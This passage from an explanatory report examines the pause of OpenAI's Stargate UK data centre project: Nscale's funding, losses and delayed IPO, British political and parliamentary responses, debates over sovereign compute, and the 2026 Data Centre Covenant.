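| December 2024 | $155 million | Its first large funding round |
| September 2025 | $1.1 billion | A round led by Aker, with Nvidia and Nokia |
| March 2026 | $2 billion | A round that valued Nscale at $14.6 billion |
| September 2026 | $3.36 billion | A round led by the investment firm Third Point |
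| November 2026 | $1 billion | Nvidia, in a deal due to close around 16 November |

Aker put in $285 million in cash and land for a 9.3 per cent stake in Nscale, according to Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025). That implies a valuation of about $3.1 billion, so Nscale's valuation rose nearly fivefold in less than six months. The March round included funds that investors had already advanced in return for future shares. In September 2026, Nscale raised slightly less than the $3.5 billion it had wanted, according to Stanciuc's *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point* (2026).

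Nscale now has a real business, but most of what it has sold has not been built yet. By November 2026 it had seven active sites and about 50,000 GPUs running, out of 461,000 planned, according to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026). At the end of August it had about 25,000. It also had trouble in Norway, where Wheatley mentions leaking cooling systems and a fire. The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* calls it a "puny, relatively new entrant" among the companies that rent out AI chips.

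Nscale had contracts worth $103.4 billion but lost $1.02 billion in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*). EconoTimes gives estimates, which auditors had not reviewed, from an amended filing for the first nine months of the year: revenue of $307.5 million, a net loss of $1.69 billion, and $5.5 billion of debt against $3.6 billion in cash. Revenue was higher in the third quarter than in the whole first half. About half the net loss arose outside the company's operations, probably from interest and changes in the value of its financing. Heavy losses are normal for a company building this fast, and its reliance on Microsoft and Anthropic for about 85 per cent of the contracts is a greater risk.

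Nscale had hoped to list its shares in New York before the end of 2026. In September it was reportedly seeking a valuation of $35 billion (Telecompaper's *Nscale sets co-ordinates for IPO in New York*). By 3 December it had postponed the listing to 2027, probably March, and investors were suggesting a valuation of only $16 billion to $19 billion (Eastmoney's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026)). Eastmoney's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026) attributes the delay to construction problems in Britain and Norway and weaker confidence in AI infrastructure.

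The delay makes new British projects harder to fund. Nscale must raise at least $30 billion to build Anthropic's data centre in West Virginia, and Anthropic can end that $44.6 billion contract if the financing fails. Nscale has also slowed its hiring and told investors that it will need more money in 2027. A British project without a committed customer would probably be a low priority for Nscale.

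### Was Nscale ready to build Stargate UK?

Nscale's finances in September 2025 are one reason for doubt. On the earlier estimate, equipment and buildings for the first 8,000 GPUs would have cost about £730 million ($985 million), more than 40 times the company's revenue for the previous nine months. The $1.1 billion it raised a week after the announcement would have covered this but left very little for its other projects. Nscale would normally have borrowed most of the money, but it had no contract from OpenAI to borrow against.

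The project's size is another reason. Five months after OpenAI's first chips were due, Nscale had about 25,000 GPUs running worldwide, so the British project would have increased its active fleet by almost a third. The scaffolding yard at Loughton and the lack of any recorded Nscale meeting at Cobalt Park also suggest its British plans were at an early stage.

However, Nscale started up new sites in Portugal and Norway in the first half of 2026. In Portugal, it uses a building owned by another developer, Start Campus, and its initial deployment there for Microsoft is about 12,600 GPUs. That is larger than the first stage of Stargate UK and similar to what Nscale might have installed in an existing hall near Newcastle. Nscale could evidently install chips when it had a paying customer, as it did in Portugal.

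OpenAI has not publicly blamed Nscale. It also planned to use capacity at Narvik through Microsoft, which would have made little sense if it thought Nscale could not build a data centre. It might still have preferred Microsoft to carry the risk of delays. The grid problem at Loughton became public three months after the pause and concerned London's network, which limits its value as evidence. OpenAI could have read about the scaffolding yard in March, but by then almost no time was left to prepare the British chips.

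Nscale's lack of preparation probably contributed to the missed date, but the evidence that it caused OpenAI to pause is circumstantial. OpenAI had given Nscale no order to prepare for, which may be why Nscale was unprepared. An order for the 8,000 GPUs or a lease on a data hall, dated before the end of 2025, would show that Nscale was ready and that OpenAI was the one holding back. Neither company has published one.

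## The political response in Britain

Critics of the government treated the pause as evidence of its failures, while ministers denied that British conditions had caused it. Neither side published evidence of OpenAI's reasons beyond the company's own statement. By December 2026 the government had new ministers and a new data centre policy, but OpenAI had not restarted the project.

### What the critics argued

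Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, blamed energy costs, uncertainty and the government's courting of big technology firms. High energy costs were already a problem when the Conservatives were in office. His criticism about uncertainty is fairer after the copyright decision in March, although that decision mattered more for training models than for running them. His complaint about courting big firms makes sense if he meant that ministers put more work into announcements than into the conditions investors need. Otherwise it is hard to reconcile with his other two points, because cheaper power and looser rules would also be ways of courting OpenAI.

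Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, warned against depending on American companies. The pause supports her warning to some extent, since ministers had promoted Stargate UK as a source of sovereign capacity and an American company was able to suspend it. But no British hospital or bank lost a service, because OpenAI had never taken up any of the chips. Using a British supplier such as Nscale would not have removed the dependence, since Nscale itself relies on American chips and customers.

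The Labour MP Clive Lewis accused ministers of dressing up press releases as policy. The government's claim in September 2025 that OpenAI would "take" the chips is good evidence for his accusation. The AI Growth Zones involve real policy, such as changes to planning and grid rules, but the government has been slow to deliver some of it. In November 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced a delivery unit to act as a single contact point for investors in the zones. Five months later, after the pause, Kanishka Narayan was still telling MPs that the department "will set up" this unit, according to Parallel Parliament.

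Some criticism exaggerated what the country had lost. In *Thousands of North East jobs at risk as OpenAI pulls back* (2026), published the day after the pause, Matt Vickers, the Conservative MP for Stockton West, called Stargate UK a £31 billion project and linked it to as many as 5,000 skilled jobs. Both figures belonged to wider packages, but the government had announced them in the same week as Stargate UK and never gave separate figures for the project.

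### The £100 billion reply

The government replied that Britain had attracted more than £100 billion of private investment in AI and that it was continuing to work with OpenAI. None of ministers' written answers about the pause in April explains how officials reached the £100 billion figure.

In November 2025 the department said that it had "secured" over £70 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in the previous 12 months, a figure that counts announcements by companies. It also forecast that its growth zone policies could unlock up to £100 billion. If the April total is an update of the £70 billion figure, announced investment grew by about £30 billion in five months. Officials may instead have taken the total from the forecast, in which case they presented potential investment as already secured.

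Two investment packages could account for part of the total. Companies pledged £31 billion alongside the UK-US technology agreement, and in January 2026 ministers expected at least £28 billion for the five growth zones, according to a statement published by UK Parliament. Even if the two do not overlap, they add up to £59 billion, leaving at least £41 billion to come from other announcements.

The government had advertised up to £30 billion for the North East zone alone, so the national figure of £28 billion must leave out most or all of the hypothetical £20 billion from future partners there. Ministers described the national figure more cautiously after the pause. In January they expected "at least" £28 billion, but in April Narayan wrote that the zones had "the potential to deliver" that amount.

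More fundamentally, the £100 billion is a weak answer to the criticism because ministers had put no value on Stargate UK, so OpenAI could pause the project without reducing the total. The department was also not auditing whether companies kept their pledges. In March an MP had asked what checks it made before announcing Nscale's $2.5 billion pledge. Narayan (2026), in *Nscale*, replied only that delivery and commercial plans were for the lead investor to confirm.

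### What ministers told Parliament

Ministers answered at least four written questions about the pause between 20 and 29 April.

| Date | Minister | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Michael Shanks, energy minister | Have electricity prices affected investment in AI data centres? | Officials are working with technology companies and will consult on the discount |
| 21 April | Kanishka Narayan, junior technology minister | How does the pause affect the North East zone? | Energy pricing and regulation have not changed, and Cobalt Park is talking to other customers |
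| 28 April | Kanishka Narayan | How will the department prevent more withdrawals? | Investment decisions are "a matter for private companies" |
| 29 April | Baroness Lloyd, government whip in the Lords | How will Britain stay attractive to investors? | OpenAI is adjusting its plans worldwide and expanding in London |

Shanks's answer to the MP, *Electricity* (2026), did not include the requested assessment. It mentions the planned consultation on electricity discounts and the AI Energy Council, where officials meet companies such as Microsoft and Google. The department had still not consulted on the discounts five months after announcing them.

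Baroness Lloyd (2026), in *Capital Investment*, went furthest in disputing OpenAI's account. Lloyd attributed the pause to a "wider recalibration of its global Stargate programme" rather than to conditions specific to Britain. The government was in effect telling Parliament that the company's public explanation was incomplete. Lloyd cited no evidence for this, but OpenAI's decisions in Texas and Norway support it. However, "recalibration" understates OpenAI's failure to reach agreements with Nscale in two countries, and OpenAI was still expanding quickly in the United States.

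The ministers' answers are also in some tension. Lloyd denied that British conditions were to blame, then promised to reduce energy costs and remove regulatory barriers. Both positions can hold if conditions were poor but did not cause OpenAI's decision. But ministers could hardly admit that energy prices put off investors while claiming that OpenAI had other reasons, so none of them said how much prices mattered.

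Narayan said that Cobalt Park was in talks with "a number of alternative offtake customers", which suggests that other companies were interested in the site despite British prices. He named none of them, and a customer for ordinary cloud services would not replace the sovereign AI capacity that ministers had advertised.

### Industry witnesses at a select committee

Five days after the pause, the Commons Business and Trade Committee questioned three industry representatives about AI infrastructure. Sarah Edwards, who chaired the session, mentioned the pause in the opening question. The committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), is more detailed than the ministers' answers, but all three witnesses represented businesses that would gain from cheaper power or quicker connections.

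Matthew Evans of techUK, the technology industry's trade body, quoted estimates by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, that energy for a 100 MW data centre costs about £220 million a year in Britain, £156 million in France, £67 million in Sweden and £55 million in the United States. For a data centre running at full power all year, the British figure equals £251 per MWh. That is close to the average industrial price, but a very large customer would probably pay less, so the estimate likely overstates the gap.

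Clinton Hasell of Kao Data, a British data centre company, said that energy made up half of a customer's costs in its buildings, compared with 15 per cent in the United States. Those costs cover space in a data centre but not the customer's own computers. At Stargate UK, OpenAI would also have paid for the use of expensive GPUs, and electricity would have been about 16 per cent of the combined cost on the estimates used earlier. A landlord can therefore regard energy as the dominant cost even though it is a fairly small one for a company buying AI computing capacity.

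The witnesses disagreed about copyright. Hasell said services running a finished model were not subject to the restrictions that keep companies from training models in Britain. Hugh Milward, a vice president at Microsoft, replied that limits on data mining also affect running and adjusting models, because both require computers to read data. Hasell's view implies that copyright law was not an obstacle to Stargate UK. Milward's view is closer to the law, although the restrictions would affect only some of the work OpenAI planned.

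They agreed that slow grid connections were a serious problem. Hasell had been told that a site in Harlow would have to wait until 2037 for more power, and Milward said that Microsoft was planning a data centre in the north of England that it could not switch on until 2033. Slow connections were holding back companies that wanted to build, including in the north, though apparently not at Cobalt Park.

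### Reactions in the North East

Regional leaders mostly tried to limit the damage to the area's reputation. The North East Combined Authority said the region was "open for business" and that "our direction has not changed", according to Prolific North's *There is still a strong plan for the AI Growth Zone*. David Dunn, chief executive of the industry network Dynamo North East, had said in September that Stargate UK would help make the region known as a global technology hub. After the pause, he said there was still a strong plan for the growth zone.

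John McCabe, chief executive of the North East Chamber of Commerce, was more critical. He called the pause a "setback" and wanted the government to deal with energy costs and regulation nationally. The chamber was eager to "see this project through", but it and the combined authority had little influence over electricity prices or copyright law and could not make OpenAI sign a contract.

Richard Whittle, professor of AI and public policy at the University of Salford, saw the pause as a warning about national conditions, not a judgement on the North East. He argued that even the growth zones would struggle unless power, permits and policy improved greatly. He preferred to call British regulation "uncertain" rather than unfavourable, and thought OpenAI's reasoning was sound.

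However, the pause was a poor test of the growth zones because most of their benefits, including the electricity discount, did not yet exist. Whittle saw the QTS project at Cambois as a sign that the region was still credible, but it is also evidence that national conditions were not bad enough to stop development there.

Whittle also suggested that OpenAI might have faced political pressure not to invest in Britain, but there is no public evidence of this. A more convincing point was that the pause showed the weakness of relying on foreign partners to build British AI capacity. This is true whatever OpenAI's reasons were, since Britain had no contract requiring the company to stay.

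### How much control Britain would have gained

Ministers had promoted Stargate UK as sovereign compute, but its chips and models would have come from American companies. Milward told the committee that even experts used "sovereign" in different ways. About 1,500 of Microsoft's roughly 10,000 AI services ran entirely in Britain, and he said that whether this was enough depended on which risks the country wanted to avoid. A parliamentary committee also asked the technology department, DSIT, to define sovereign AI capability and explain how it would measure this.

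A data centre in Britain would have given the country some control, because British courts and regulators would have had jurisdiction over the building, the machines and any records that customers kept there. Narayan told MPs in October 2025 that planned cyber security legislation would cover OpenAI's operations in the shared data centres that the legislation regulated, according to Parallel Parliament. HM Treasury later argued that data centres in Britain would also give the country more options if computing power were in short supply worldwide.

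If OpenAI had rented all the chips at Stargate UK, it could have used them for customers abroad during a shortage, unless its contracts reserved capacity for British customers. OpenAI would also have decided which models to offer, what to charge and when to withdraw old versions. As an American company, it would have remained subject to American law, including the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities use a legal order to demand data that an American company controls, even if the company stores it abroad. The American government can also restrict exports of advanced chips, which would matter when the British machines needed replacing.

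Publicly owned computers would solve some of these problems.

| | Stargate UK, as proposed | Publicly owned computers |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the machines | Nscale | The state or a university |
| Maker of the chips | Nvidia | Usually also an American company |
| Models | OpenAI's | Any that the operator can develop, license or download |
| Who decides who may use them | OpenAI, within its contracts | The government or the public operator |
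| Who pays | OpenAI and its customers | Taxpayers |

Britain had two national supercomputers at the time of the committee's hearing. The larger, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, opened in 2025 with about 5,400 Nvidia chips, fewer than the 8,000 in the first stage of Stargate UK. Both machines mainly serve researchers. To run AI for hospitals and government departments, the state would have to buy more machines and staff them day and night. Matching the first stage of Stargate UK would cost the public about £730 million, on the earlier estimate. The state would still need a licence from OpenAI to run the company's models on them.

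Supporters of partnerships with American companies can argue that public ownership would cost taxpayers a great deal and still leave Britain dependent on foreign chips. When asked in March about relying on a few large American firms, Narayan (2026) answered in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government wanted its partnerships to support "long-term UK capability". The government also has a Sovereign AI Unit that backs British companies. Critics can reply that a partnership builds little British capability if the foreign partner owns the most valuable part and can leave when it likes.

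Milward questioned whether keeping data at home makes it safer, telling the committee that "more secure is more secure" wherever the data is. Microsoft has an interest in this view because it sells services from data centres in many countries. But the view is right about hackers, who can attack a badly protected computer in Britain from anywhere. Hasell, whose company sells space in British data centres, warned that Britain would "lose control and access" if companies ran its AI services abroad. That argument is stronger for legal disputes and shortages than for cyber security.

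Stargate UK would have done little for a defence department worried that an American company or government might cut off its access to AI models. To guard against that, Britain would need models it could run without the developer's permission, whether on its own machines or Nscale's.

### New ministers and the 2030 target

By September 2026 Andy Burnham was prime minister, and Narayan had become Minister for Artificial Intelligence, with the right to attend cabinet. The post covered the Cabinet Office and a merged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a House of Commons letter congratulating Narayan on the appointment.

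By then, political pressure was coming both from people who had wanted OpenAI's data centre and from people who wanted fewer data centres. In late August the Green Party called on the government to "put the brakes" on new ones. The government replied that there should be no "blank cheque for Big Tech" and that developers must plan to use clean power. Rosa Curling, co-executive director of the campaign group Foxglove, welcomed the phrase but said that without urgent action the public would bear the environmental and social burden (Hegarty (2026), in *Foxglove comment on UK Green Party’s call to “put the brakes”*).

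Two weeks later, Burnham rejected a halt to new data centres (Stan, 2026, *Burnham won’t pause UK data centres as jobs claims disputed*). The same article covers a report by the think tank Verdant, which predicted only a quarter of the jobs that techUK had forecast. At the end of September, Narayan called for faster data centre construction to give Britain sovereign computing capacity, according to *英国人工智能大臣：必须加快数据中心建设* (2026), a Chinese news summary from 格隆汇.

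The new government set out its policy in the Data Centre Covenant, which HM Treasury published with the Budget on 28 October. The Covenant estimated that Britain would need 6 GW of AI data centre capacity by 2030 to protect its national interest. The Treasury did not promise that anyone would build this capacity, although the figure is usually called a target.

The size of the task depends on what the 6 GW includes. Clark and colleagues, in their briefing for MPs, describe it as data centre capacity in general. Britain has about 2 GW of that, so it would need another 4 GW in about four years, or roughly one and a half campuses the size of Cambois every year. The Treasury wrote "AI data centre capacity", which excludes buildings that only host websites or company records, so the gap could be closer to 6 GW. Kroll forecasts 6.3 GW for all British data centres in 2030, which would just meet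 a target for general capacity but fall well short of one for AI capacity alone.

Stargate UK would have made little difference to either. At its full size it would have supplied about 67 MW, around 1 per cent of the 6 GW. The pause mattered to the government mainly because it might discourage other investors.

Under the voluntary covenant, developers of "strategic" data centres can get faster grid connections if they meet tests on energy costs, local investment, the environment, jobs and security. Clark and colleagues add that the most important projects will be able to generate their own power, for example with gas turbines, while they wait for a connection. The next day, Koopman (2026) pointed out in *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* that projects were also stuck in planning, which a quicker connection would not fix.

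These measures would help a site like Loughton much more than Cobalt Park. They also did little to meet OpenAI's conditions, since they dealt with the speed of grid connections, not power prices or copyright.

Dan Tomlinson, the growth minister, defended the policy in an interview with the Financial Times in November. Tomlinson said Britain would need more data centres as AI spread through the economy, but "we won't allow that growth to come at any cost". According to International Business Times' *UK Minister Backs Data Center Expansion Despite Growing International Backlash* (2026), Tomlinson wanted to avoid an American-style "free-for-all" by requiring local investment, jobs and community consent. Days earlier, voters in at least 38 American jurisdictions had backed measures to restrict or block data centres.

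The following week, the chancellor, John Healey, argued more specifically that data should stay in Britain when AI is used with NHS health records or for national security. He told The Times that the country therefore had to develop more data centres (Jarvis (2026), in *John Healey says "we have to develop more data centres"*). This was potentially the most important change for Stargate UK since the pause, because a rule keeping NHS records in the country when AI systems process them could create the customers that OpenAI had never publicly identified. But Healey stated a preference, with no contract or budget, and any company with computers in Britain could compete for the work.

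### Stargate UK in December 2026

As of 6 December 2026, there was no public sign that OpenAI had resumed, changed or cancelled Stargate UK. The Guardian published the latest substantial reporting on the project in July. Neither OpenAI nor Nscale had announced a contract for the British chips or a new date for installing them.
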